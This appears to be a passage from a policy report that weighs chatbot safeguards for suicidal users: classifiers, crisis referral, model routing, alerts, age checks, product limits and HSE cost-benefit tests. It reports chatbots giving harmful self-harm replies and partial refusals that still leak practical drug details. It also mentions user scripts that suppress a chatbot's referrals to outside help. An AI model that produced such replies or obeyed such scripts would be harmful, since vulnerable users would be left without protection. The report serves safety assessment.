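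Other tests of the same models gave very different results. On ten self-harm prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, 12% of GPT-5's replies were harmful, 44% of GPT-5.1's and 29% of GPT-5.2's. When the user added that the request was for a presentation, GPT-5.1's figure rose to 54%. Yet all three models scored 100% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly unsafe requests. A provider could have quoted a perfect score for a model that failed almost half the time on the self-harm prompts. OpenAI has replaced these models too, but the choice of test will matter just as much for their successors.

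A safeguard can also fail if the chatbot withholds only part of the harmful information. Anthropic found that when users asked about illegal drugs, Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the exact request but then give related practical details, often while discouraging drug use. The same behaviour in a conversation about self-harm could defeat the purpose of refusing.

Withholding information about suicide methods could help by delaying a person in crisis, though a provider might argue that it achieves little because the information is a web search away. Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, makes the case for withholding through an interview with the clinical psychologist Ursula Whiteside. She said that reducing access to a person's preferred method is among the most effective forms of suicide prevention, and that people in crisis often do not realise how much the urge may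 weaken within hours or days. Her evidence concerns access to the means themselves, so it supports withholding information only indirectly, and nobody has measured how many deaths a chatbot's refusal prevents.

Legitimate users lose so little when a chatbot refuses to describe ways to die that this uncertainty hardly matters. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 gave no harmful replies to single messages that posed a potential self-harm risk, and it refused only 0.45% of harmless questions on the subject. A provider could not defend answering requests for ways to die unless it could show that legitimate users would otherwise lose much more than this.

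### Risk classifiers

A risk classifier gives the provider a second chance to detect danger that the chatbot has missed. Stamatis and colleagues describe Ash's classifier as having two stages. A fast model scans the user's messages and flags anything that might concern self-harm, even though this produces many false alarms. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages. If it confirms a risk of suicide, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

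Using two stages reduces the running cost. Suppose a service handles 10 million messages a day, and its checker reads 2,000 tokens of recent conversation and writes ten each time. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, checking every message would cost about $60m a year. If a first stage passed on only 1% of messages, the checker would cost about $600,000 a year. Both figures are high estimates, since a provider could use a much cheaper model.

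The audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, described earlier, also gives some idea of how much a classifier misses. The classifier had flagged 456 of the conversations that a language model picked out as possibly involving self-harm. Psychologists read the unflagged ones that met the study's threshold for review and found a genuine risk in 80. Even if all 456 flags were right, the classifier caught only about 85% of the genuine cases. Ash itself offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed.

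The classifier and the conversational model worked well together because they missed different things. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal urges, and later used only the code. The classifier didn't flag these messages, but the conversational model recognised the code and gave crisis resources. A classifier may be more useful when the model has settled into a role and stopped treating what the user says as serious.

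Ash's classifier reads only the user's messages, so it would not detect a chatbot that had begun to encourage self-harm if the user's own words stayed mild. To catch this, a provider needs to check the chatbot's replies as well. That costs more, but it directly targets one of the most dangerous hazards.

Passive suicidal ideation is hard for models and classifiers to detect because the user may not mention suicide. Hanson describes pilot studies in which language models responded well to explicit intentions but inconsistently to passive or ambiguous signs. In the clinicians' test of OLMo, the model acknowledged the risk in an estimated 85% of opening messages that disclosed past self-injury, but only 27% of those that disclosed past suicidal thoughts. The Character.AI personas in the Singapore experiment showed the opposite pattern, missing explicit plans more often than thoughts, and a single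 sensitivity figure would hide either weakness.

When a remark is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask what the person means. Judd and colleagues cite clinical research which found that asking people about suicide does not give them the idea and may even reduce suicidal thoughts. In that research, people rather than machines asked the questions, but a gentle question takes almost no time or effort. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than Mythos 5 did. If the lonely man said that everyone would be better off without him, his companion app could ask whether he was thinking about suicide and use his answer to decide whether to offer a helpline.

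The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. An unnecessary banner is a small annoyance, but wrongly ending a conversation may do harm, so a provider can set a lower threshold for the banner. A large service would struggle to justify having no classifier, because it can protect many people for a fixed cost. A very small provider has a better argument for going without one if its model already performs well, though it can also buy a classifier instead of building one. It should test any classifier it buys, because SimpleSafetyTests reported that OpenAI's content moderation service scored only 70%.

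### Referring the user to a crisis service

Showing a helpline number is the cheapest safeguard, and it has broad support in law and among companies and clinicians. Yet chatbots do not always do it properly. OLMo nearly always told clients to seek some kind of help, but it named a specific service in only 41% of replies. "Talk to someone you trust" may be little use to someone who came to the chatbot because they had no one they trusted. The number also has to be right for the user's country, because giving a British user an American helpline is in effect no referral.

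Users can switch off some referrals to outside help. Whiteside told Frances that suicidal people share scripts online that tell a chatbot to act as a named therapist and never mention professionals or outside help. Such an instruction may stop the model from including a referral in its reply, so the provider should also have a banner triggered by a separate classifier, which doesn't depend on the reply.

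The evidence that chatbots can deliver a referral is far better than the evidence that people act on one. Counting banners shows only how often the provider offered help. With users' consent and a helpline's cooperation, a provider could count how many people tried to reach the helpline and how many got through. It could then test whether a button that starts the call works better than a number on the screen. Whiteside wants chatbot companies to help fund crisis services so that someone is available to take direct handoffs. She suggests that the chatbot offer to connect anyone who may harm themselves that day at once, and stay with them while they talk.

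A provider could not justify leaving out referral, even if it helps only a few users, because it costs almost nothing. But referral is not enough by itself. Some users will already have tried the helpline, or will ignore the banner and keep talking, so the chatbot's next reply still has to be safe.

### Routing to another model

Some providers use a fast model for ordinary conversation and a slower one for difficult questions. When a classifier detects distress, the provider can move the conversation to whichever model handles distress better. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply.

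OpenAI's scores from the following months show why the choice of model needs care. Both models in this table have since been replaced.

| Test category | GPT-5 reasoning model | Fast GPT-5, October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent | 95.9% | 89.3% |
| Self-harm instructions | 97.9% | 94.3% |
| Mental health emergencies | 46.6% | 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 81.2% | 98.6% |

Routing to the reasoning model would have helped with explicit self-harm but made things much worse for someone showing signs of psychosis or mania, or growing attached to the chatbot. Many people in crisis have more than one of these problems. OpenAI had trained the fast model on the newer categories (psychosis, mania and attachment) but had not yet done the same for the reasoning model, so the more capable model was not always safer.

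Routing fails whenever the classifier does, because only the classifier triggers the switch to another model. The switch can also make the chatbot suddenly more formal, which a user who has just disclosed something painful to a familiar character may experience as rejection. The provider can reduce this risk by passing on the conversation and instructing the new model to keep a similar manner, though copying a persona that has begun to romanticise death would defeat the purpose of switching.

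Providers can afford the extra computing when few conversations need it. Twenty exchanges of ordinary length with Fable 5.2 would cost about a dollar at list price, even if the model reprocessed the whole conversation each time. A provider can leave routing out mainly when its default model is already the safest available, because routing would then add nothing. The gap between companion apps and the safest systems in the Singapore experiment suggests that the case for routing is much stronger for a companion app that runs on a weaker model.

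### Ending the conversation, and the harm a refusal can do

Ending a conversation guarantees that the chatbot says nothing more that is dangerous, and it saves the provider money. But it also removes any comfort or contact the user was getting. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, but told them not to use it if a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm.

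Ni and Yang (2025) make the fullest argument that a refusal can itself cause harm, in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*. They describe "abrupt refusal secondary harm", the distress a user may feel when a safety rule suddenly cuts off an emotional conversation. They argue that some people turn to a chatbot because lack of money, shame or isolation keeps them from other help. As the chatbot responds warmly, these users come to feel safe with it and disclose more, so a scripted refusal comes just when they are disclosing the most. The user may take it as a judgement on what they said and become less willing to tell anyone else. Therapists' ethical rules forbid stopping treatment suddenly and without preparation, which counts as abandonment.

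The evidence for this is thin. Ni and Yang's main example is an anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, by a user who had felt complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. They also quote users who found refusals "arbitrary" or "unsettling". People who had a bad experience are more likely to post about it, and these accounts don't show how often such distress occurs or whether it leads to self-harm. Ni and Yang acknowledge this and call their paper a viewpoint. Judd and colleagues add evidence that at least one model withdraws as users disclose more, but clinicians played the users, so the study could not show how a person in crisis would feel.

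Refusing a request is different from turning away the person who made it. Almost nobody argues that a chatbot should supply a method of suicide to avoid seeming cold, but people disagree about what it should say after refusing.

Ni and Yang propose a staged process they call the compassionate completion standard. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis. If it detects danger, it slows the conversation, acknowledges the user's feelings and says in ordinary language that a safety rule may restrict the topic. It then offers two to four safe choices, such as doing a calming exercise, messaging a friend or calling a helpline, and helps with the one the user picks. It also makes clear that the limit comes from its design and is not the user's fault.

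Much of this is sensible and inexpensive, but no trial has tested it, and parts of it may conflict with other safeguards. In the last stage, the chatbot tells users they can continue the work when they return, which could deepen dependence on a companion app. A menu of choices may also be too much for someone in immediate danger. Whiteside would have the chatbot give more direction as a user's distress rises and repeat that it is a machine. But Ni and Yang would have it talk about taking the next step together, which a user might reasonably hear as coming from a friend.

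The Ash app uses a simpler design, a banner beside the conversation that can offer crisis resources without interrupting the user. This is particularly useful when someone mentions a suicide attempt from years ago and wants to talk about something else.

A provider could test these designs more safely than most treatments by randomly assigning users in distress to one of two replies that clinicians consider safe. Both replies would withhold dangerous information and offer a helpline. The provider could compare how many users contacted the helpline, kept talking or left at once, and ask those willing to answer how they felt the next day. The trial would be far too small to detect a difference in deaths, but it could show whether one wording leads more people to leave.

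Until somebody does this, a policy of never ending a conversation because a user has mentioned suicide is easy to defend, as long as the replies that follow are reasonably safe. A policy of ending such conversations is harder to defend, because the provider would have to explain why it left people alone when it could have withheld the information and kept talking. If its model is so unreliable that ending the conversation is safer than replying, the provider should fix or replace the model, and connect the user to a human helper in the meantime.

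Role-play is a partial exception. When a companion character begins to present death as a reunion, the app should stop playing the character. It can still continue the conversation in a plain voice and ask the user whether they are thinking of killing themselves.

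## Judge age checks, alerts to other people and limits on the product

A safer reply helps only the person talking to the chatbot, and only during that conversation. A provider can also change who may use the chatbot, who else learns that a user is in crisis, and what the product does. These measures can reach people whom a good reply would not help, but they do more harm to other users' privacy, access and trust. Many also rely on a detector, and a detector that looks accurate may still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

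### Why most alerts are false alarms

Consider a million users in one week, of whom 0.15% are at risk, the share that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. The share of alerts that are right is therefore

1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

This happens more because the risk is rare than because of any fault in the detector. In a clinic where one patient in ten was at risk, 91% of the same detector's alerts would be right. Among chatbot users, its specificity would have to reach about 99.985% for 90% of its alerts to be right.

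Whether it is good enough for 12% of alerts to be correct depends on what the provider does with them. There are about 7.4 false alarms for every correct alert, so acting on the alerts does more good than harm only if acting on a correct one helps more than 7.4 times as much as acting on a false one hurts. Showing a helpline number easily meets this test, because someone who doesn't need it can ignore it.

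Calling the police does not pass the test. For every million users, it would send officers to almost 10,000 people a week who were not at risk. An unexpected visit can frighten people and reveal private matters to their families or neighbours, and it sometimes ends in force or detention. It can also harm people who are at risk, which reduces the benefit of the correct alerts.

Even a correct alert rarely means that someone is about to die. As a crude comparison, if all of the roughly 1,700 suicides expected each week among ChatGPT's users were among the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate, about 1 in 700 of those people would die that week.

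A second check increases the share of true cases among the alerts that are passed on. Suppose trained reviewers read every alert, recognise 90% of the true cases and dismiss 95% of the false alarms.

| Stage | People at risk | Other people | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

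The two stages together miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk, compared with 150 for the detector alone. A provider should therefore show the helpline number after the first stage and use the second only before taking more intrusive steps.

### Human reviewers and the police

If each alert took five minutes to review, the reviews in this example would take about 945 hours a week for every million users, or 25 full-time staff. At £40,000 a year each, employing them would cost about £1m a year. They would also have to work nights and weekends, because an alert left until Monday may be useless.

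OpenAI adopted human review for teenagers in September 2025. When its system detects signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, a small trained team reviews the case and decides whether to alert the parent. In August 2025 the company said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It then announced an exception for teenagers in imminent danger whose parents it could not reach.

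Social media offers an older precedent. Facebook has used software and human reviewers to find posts about suicide since 2017. In 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said this had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people. The figure doesn't show how many of them were in danger or what happened to them afterwards.

Referral may also achieve less in Britain than a provider expects. Since 2023, police forces in England have been adopting the Right Care, Right Person policy, which limits their attendance at health and welfare calls mainly to those involving an immediate risk of death or serious harm. A company abroad that has a user's email address but no street address would struggle to show that a case meets that threshold.

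The larger drawback is lost trust, because a detector can use only what people write. The psychiatrist John Torous told Hepburn in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* that people need to know whether they are connecting to a person, a chatbot or both, or they will not share what they are experiencing. Hepburn also recounts the 2023 backlash against Koko, a mental health company that critics accused of using AI to help write supportive messages to about 4,000 people without informed consent. Its co-founder replied that both senders and recipients had opted in. A provider whose staff read conversations should likewise tell users beforehand, even though some will then disclose less.

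A provider can easily defend not calling the police when its only evidence is a classifier's flag, but having no emergency procedure at all is harder to defend. If a user writes that they have already hurt themselves and a reviewer believes them, an ambulance could save their life. Such cases should be rare enough that writing the procedure and training the reviewers would add little to the cost of review.

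### Telling a parent or a friend

Parents and friends can do things that a company cannot, such as sitting with someone or making the home safer. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours, switch off memory and receive alerts about acute distress. Character.AI had introduced a weaker version that March, a weekly email that showed parents how long their child spent on the service and which characters they talked to, but not the conversations. The Kentucky Attorney General, who is suing Character.AI, alleges that it lacks parental controls and exposes children to chats about self-harm without their parents' knowledge.

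Linked accounts protect only teenagers whose families set them up. Teenagers whose parents take no interest get no benefit, and they may be in more danger than average. For others, a parent may be contributing to their distress, and an alert could reveal the child's sexuality or a report of abuse to a parent the child fears. A reviewer can sometimes spot this risk, but automatic alerts are sent without that check. The provider should tell teenagers what would trigger an alert, and should leave the conversation out of the alert unless the parent needs it to keep the child safe.

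Human review is particularly important before alerting parents. If teenagers were at risk at the same rate as the users in the example and the detector sent alerts without review, 88 of every 100 parents alerted would receive a frightening message about a child who was not at risk. Some parents would stop taking the alerts seriously, and some children would move to a chatbot their parents did not know about.

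In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards to age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank partly funded by technology companies, and argues that many of the nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety copy measures that failed on social media. Parental controls do not restrict adults and they let families choose, but they leave the work to parents, whereas the reasonably practicable test concerns what the provider could do.

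For adults, the equivalent is a trusted contact whom the user chooses in advance, an idea OpenAI raised in August 2025. It respects consent better than any other kind of alert, but it works only if the user has someone to name and is willing to name them. A provider could ask all users to choose a contact when they sign up, since most are well then and the question carries no stigma. The chatbot could also offer to help a user in distress write to a friend, which leaves the decision with the user and needs no detector.

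No published study appears to show whether alerts to parents or friends reduce self-harm. A provider could learn a lot by asking the people it alerted whether the warning was right and what they did next.

### Checking users' ages

Age assurance means checking or estimating whether a user is a child. The weakest method is to ask for a date of birth. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites a survey by the charity Internet Matters in which 32% of children admitted they had bypassed an age check. The most common way was to enter a false birth date, followed by borrowing someone else's account.

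Large providers have begun to estimate age from behaviour instead. OpenAI started in January 2026. On 19 August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which aims to filter out content that promotes self-harm, and it automatically gives teen accounts to registered users whom its system estimates are under 18 (Koh 2026, *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*). Anthropic only allows adults to use Claude. Character.AI built its own age model in 2025. According to *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, adults whom the model misclassifies as minors have to prove their age to Persona, an identity-checking company, for example with a government document.

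An age model produces false alarms too. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users when it introduced its model, and its chief executive said that fewer than 10% of them gave their age as under 18. If 2 million were minors and the model classified 95% of minors and 95% of adults correctly, it would flag 1.9 million minors and 900,000 adults, so almost a third of the people flagged would be adults.

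The effect on those adults matters as much as their number. Losing a companion chatbot until they upload a passport harms them more than getting a stricter chatbot for a few days, and the upload creates a new risk. In October 2025 the messaging company Discord said that hackers might have obtained identity documents of about 70,000 users from a supplier that handled age appeals. A provider can reduce the harm by offering a check that needs no document and by deleting the evidence once the check is complete.

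British adults may find it harder to prove their age to chatbots than to social media. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) predicts that many adults will not need new checks on social media because they have held an account for more than 16 years, have linked a credit card or use an email address that is already age-verified. No ChatGPT account is close to 16 years old. An account's age also shows only that someone is over 16, while the government's planned chatbot rules apply to everyone under 18.

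There is little evidence yet on how much such checks protect children. At a hearing in November, the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties in the Online Safety Act took effect. That is a short time, and those duties mostly concern other kinds of service, so the finding doesn't show that age checks fail on chatbots. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons considers the legal and practical challenges of age assurance "largely unresolved". The firm also cites government research that found more than a quarter of children aged 11 to 17 had used a virtual private network, which can disguise a user's location. However, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites polling by the charity Childnet that found privacy was the most common reason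 children used these networks.

The value of an age check depends on how much safer the child's version is than the adult one. The check does nothing for adults, who account for most suicides in England and Wales. If a provider needs an age gate because its adult version handles suicidal users badly, it should fix that version first. If the provider already has a safer teen mode, using an age estimate to switch it on places little burden on anyone, and failing to do so would be hard to justify.

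### Screening people before they start

A provider could also ask new users about suicidal thoughts and exclude those who report them. Clinical trials of therapy chatbots often do this to protect participants. The large general-purpose services do not appear to screen users this way, and they have good reasons not to start.

People at risk of suicide often don't say so when asked. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of people whom researchers or clinicians had asked about suicidal thoughts. About 41% of those who later died by suicide had reported such thoughts, compared with about 14% of those who did not die by suicide. A chatbot that excluded everyone who answered yes would therefore miss most of the people who later died by suicide and turn away many others who would not.

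A screening question would turn away some people who had just been honest about something painful, and they would learn to answer differently next time. It also produces health data that a company might misuse. Hepburn reports that BetterHelp and Cerebral, two online therapy companies, settled US charges in 2024 that they had shared users' health information with third parties such as Facebook and Google.

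A provider can use the same question to add support. A user who reports suicidal thoughts could get a safer model, a saved helpline number and the option of a trusted contact, and still keep access to the service. A product that claims to treat depression needs more than this, because the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, may regulate it as a medical device and it may have to state which patients it is unsuitable for.

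### Limits on time, memory and character

Models tend to fail more often in long conversations, so a provider can make conversations shorter. In February 2023, Microsoft limited Bing chatbot conversations to five turns because the chatbot behaved strangely in long exchanges, then relaxed the limit within days. A provider can therefore impose a limit almost overnight and use it as a stopgap while it repairs a model.

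Gentler limits, such as break reminders, are more common. OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, but its figures on how teenagers respond to them are weak evidence because they lack a comparison group. Reminders cost almost nothing to build and are less risky than a hard limit, which can cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to at that hour.

A companion chatbot that remembers every conversation can deepen a lonely man's attachment to it by mentioning his mother's illness or his weekend plans, but one that forgets everything cannot connect his warning signs from different days. The provider could keep a short-lived record of warning signs for safety, while limiting the memories used to make the companion more engaging. Users should be able to see and delete those memories. No trial appears to have measured the effect of either change on self-harm.

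Some limits on personas are much easier to judge. Lawsuits against Character.AI allege that two teenagers talked with characters that presented themselves as mental health professionals. A provider gives up little by banning characters that falsely claim to be therapists, and users who believe them could be seriously harmed, so there is almost no case for allowing them. Keeping a companion in character during a crisis is also difficult to defend. In May 2024 Alex Cardinell, chief executive of the companion app Nomi, told two journalists that the app would stay in character when a user mentioned self-harm, because he thought this was better than "corporate-speak". His worry about sounding cold is reasonable, but a plain, kind reply out of character would address it.

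### How Character.AI closed open-ended chat to teenagers

Character.AI is the clearest example of a provider limiting both its users and its product. On 29 October 2025, while it faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, the company announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would fall over the following weeks. Fortune (2025) reported that the company cited questions from regulators and promised teenagers other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* quotes an interview in which the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said "chatbots are not the way for entertainment" for teenagers.

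Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that many teenagers were unhappy about the ban. Critics of the company doubted that it would work. Bloomberg Government reported in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that Megan Garcia, who had sued the company after her son's death, called its age verification "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would verify ages. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the ban was incomplete because it left other features open to minors. No published study appears to show whether the teenagers who lost access were safer afterwards, moved to another companion app or stopped using companions.

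On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, a type of American bankruptcy that lets a company keep operating under court supervision. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in its public statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). In early December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32m, subject to court approval, and that the accounts and data of under-18s would not transfer.

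The company's finances do not show that excluding children is ruinous, though another provider might cite this case as proof. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes its figures from a news report on the chief executive's court declaration, puts spending on computing at $13.8m a month in 2024 and $10m a month in 2025. Revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3m a month. PYMNTS reported in *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* that the company was already discussing a sale or new funding in the summer of 2025, before it announced the ban. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that, according to the filings, legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but the business was unsustainable even without them.

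A rough calculation supports this. If teenagers had supplied a tenth of the revenue in the company's best month, losing them would have cost about $0.5m a month. By August 2026 the company was losing $8m to $9m a month. Children who lied about their age may have supplied more than a tenth, but even a third would be only $1.8m a month, and the company no longer had to pay for the computing that their chats used. These figures show that the company would have been in serious trouble even without the ban. They don't show that the ban was harmless to the business, because it may still have discouraged investors or slowed growth.

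Character.AI's ban shows that a companion provider can remove its central feature for minors within four weeks, so a competitor could no longer claim that this is impossible. But Lord Justice Asquith said in *Edwards* that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The ban alone doesn't show how much risk it removed or whether its cost was proportionate. Character.AI also had lawsuits and regulators to consider, so the ban may have been worth more to it than to a company that nobody had sued.

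HSE's warning against treating the practice of a few leading firms as the legal minimum also applies here. The precedent is more persuasive for other companion apps than for general assistants, which children use heavily for schoolwork. It became a little stronger in January 2026, when Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. The maker of a companion app that still offers minors open-ended chat should at least be able to explain why its product is safer than those two were. Whether it can afford the measure is a separate question, to be considered when weighing costs.

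### Withdrawing a model

A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable. The reversal imposed little burden because the previous version was still available and few people had become attached to the new one. Every provider should keep a tested earlier version ready in case it needs to withdraw a model.

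Withdrawing an established model is harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost something like a friend, and the company restored the old model to paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% is still a great many people, and those who stay with an old model to the end may be the most attached to it.

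HSE prefers removing a hazard to managing it, and withdrawing the model removes it completely. The assessor should weigh this against the distress of losing a companion, which Samaritans also warns about. Advance notice, a gradual reduction and a helpline number would lessen that distress at little cost. But if the model is actively encouraging people to harm themselves, the provider should withdraw it at once and support its users afterwards.

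### What the British government plans for children

The British government intends to make one of these limits compulsory. On 15 July 2026 it announced that chatbots must give all under-18s regular breaks. The plans also include a possible ban on some services, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sets out in its response to a public consultation:

- An expert panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner will help decide how long and how frequent the breaks should be.
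- Ministers will consider barring children from chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, where other rules are not enough.
- Under-18s will lose access to chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and other chatbots will have to keep sexual role-play from them.
- Chatbots that businesses typically use for customer service will be exempt.

None of this is in force. The government promised regulations within a year of the July document, but Figueiredo (2026) noted in *UK child-safety plans include mandatory AI chatbot breaks; no VPN ban* that the government had yet to set the detailed definitions and rules. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport expects the first regulations before the end of 2026 and their effects in spring 2027, but these regulations concern a ban on social media for under-16s. In her statement to Parliament on 8 September, *Lisa Nandy's statement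 on protecting children online*, the culture secretary promised laws against nude images on children's devices and in the apps they use, but did not mention chatbots.

In the consultation, 59% of respondents aged 16 to 21 wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations, and 68% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. The respondents were not a random sample, and their support for restrictions is not evidence that the restrictions would work.

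The government's closest evidence comes from social media trials. Around 300 teenagers spent four weeks under one of four conditions, which were a daily limit of 15 minutes per app, an overnight curfew, no social media apps, or no restriction. Those with restrictions generally reported better sleep and concentration, though some felt isolated and some tried to get round the rules. Families found the curfew the most workable. A child who relies on a companion chatbot at two in the morning might benefit more from a night-time limit than from hourly pauses, but the trials did not test chatbots or measure self-harm.

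Compulsory breaks target dependence, which few other rules address, and they are simple to build. But a badly designed break could interrupt a child in the middle of a disclosure. When Hepburn told Claude in early 2025 that she was suicidal and needed help immediately, the app replied that she had reached her message limit. Anthropic had set that limit to manage use of its service, but a compulsory break could cut a child off in the same way. The regulations should therefore let a chatbot postpone the break when a child may be in danger, and require it to show a way to reach a person whenever it stops answering.

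## Weigh the cost of a further safeguard against the risk it removes

Many of the safeguards described so far, such as writing a system prompt or keeping a tested older model in reserve, cost so little that an assessor can require them without doing any arithmetic. Measures like human review of alerts are harder to judge, and the assessor has to compare their cost with the risk they remove. At the earlier estimate of about £1m a year for every million weekly users, a provider with 10 million would pay about £10m a year for human review, and nobody knows how many deaths the reviewers would prevent.

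### The rule as a formula

The rule appears as a ratio in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views published by Britain's association of pipeline operators. A duty-holder may leave a measure out if its costs, divided by its benefits, come to more than the disproportion factor. For a safeguard that prevents deaths, the provider may leave it out only if

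*C* − *S* > *k* × *N* × *V*

Here *C* is the yearly cost of the safeguard, *S* is any money it saves the provider, *k* is the disproportion factor, *N* is the expected number of deaths the safeguard prevents in a year, and *V* is the value of preventing a fatality.

Savings from a safeguard count as a reduction in its cost, not as a benefit. If limiting conversation length costs £10m but cuts the computing bill by £2m, the net cost is £8m. Some duty-holders add savings to the benefits instead. Multiplying the benefits by a factor of 3 would then turn the £2m into £6m, which the UKOPA checklist describes as a possible bias in favour of safety.

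For *V*, HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 per fatal injury in 2024/25, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost and £570,000 is financial, mostly lost output. Researchers usually estimate such human costs by asking people what they would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, so the figure is not the price of anyone's life. If 100,000 people would each pay about £17 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1.7m to prevent one expected death.

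The £2,264,000 is a cost to society. HSE estimates that an employer bears only about £111,000 of it, or 5%. A chatbot provider that weighed a safeguard's cost only against what a user's death would cost the company would therefore spend far too little.

Costs and benefits can also fall in different years, so HSE discounts later ones. It uses the Treasury's rate of 3.5% a year for costs and an effective rate of 1.5% for health and safety benefits, because it expects the value people place on safety to grow with their incomes. The difference matters for a chemical plant that will run for decades. For a chatbot safeguard that lasts three years, the assessor can usually ignore discounting, because it lowers steady costs by about 3% and steady benefits by about 1.5%. Without discounting, a safeguard that costs £12m to build and £6m a year to run for three years costs an average of £10m a year.

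### How large the disproportion factor should be

HSE has never fixed the factor. It says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to decide when a cost is grossly disproportionate, and that it has no algorithm for doing so. Its inspectors judge each case. They do have rules of thumb, which HSE traces to its evidence to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in 1987:

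| Who is at risk | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|
| Workers | Up to 3 |
| Members of the public, low risk | 2 |
| Members of the public, high risk | 10 |

Chatbot users are members of the public, so the disproportion factor for them ranges from 2 to 10. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn note for inspectors of major hazard sites, set a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 for risks at the limit of what is tolerable. Inspectors used professional judgement between those points. A factor of 3 is a reasonable middle value for a chatbot, but no rule requires it.

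Whatever factor is used in the formula, HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for leaving a measure out, or as a way to undermine established good practice. The UKOPA checklist adds that such an analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk or override a statutory duty. If a regulator recognised crisis referral as good practice, a provider could not drop it because a cost-benefit analysis showed a poor return.

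### A safeguard that costs £10m a year

The £10m review team must prevent at least £10m / (*k* × *V*) deaths a year before the provider has to pay for it. If *k* is 2, that is £10m / (2 × £2.264m), or about 2.2 deaths a year.

The benefit should also include the injuries that the safeguard is expected to prevent. Suppose it prevents 20 non-fatal suicide attempts for every death it prevents, roughly the ratio the World Health Organization has given for whole populations. HSE has no value for an attempt. Its highest non-fatal figure is £51,100, an average for work-related ill health that keeps someone off work for a week or more. That is probably too low for an attempt that puts a person in intensive care. The 2004 draft valued a serious injury at about 11% of a death, which would be about £254,000 today.

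| Disproportion factor | Deaths only | With attempts at £51,100 each | With attempts at £254,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Each cell shows how many deaths the team must prevent each year. An assessor who counts only deaths could set this requirement three times too high. But the ratio of attempts to deaths among chatbot users is unknown, and a safeguard might not prevent attempts and deaths equally often.

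### Which assumption decides the answer

The earlier example of a provider with 10 million British users, 15,000 of them in danger, shows how the result varies. Suppose that human review and the help that follows it would remove half of the added risk. The table shows the most the provider would have to spend, counting only deaths.

| Added yearly risk to each person in danger | Deaths prevented a year | Limit at factor 2 | Limit at factor 10 |
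|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0075 | £34,000 | £170,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.075 | £340,000 | £1.7m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.75 | £3.4m | £17m |

The provider must pay £10m only in the bottom right-hand cell, and that result assumes the review removes half of the added risk. If it removed only a tenth, the limit would fall from £17m to £3.4m, and the provider would not have to pay the £10m.

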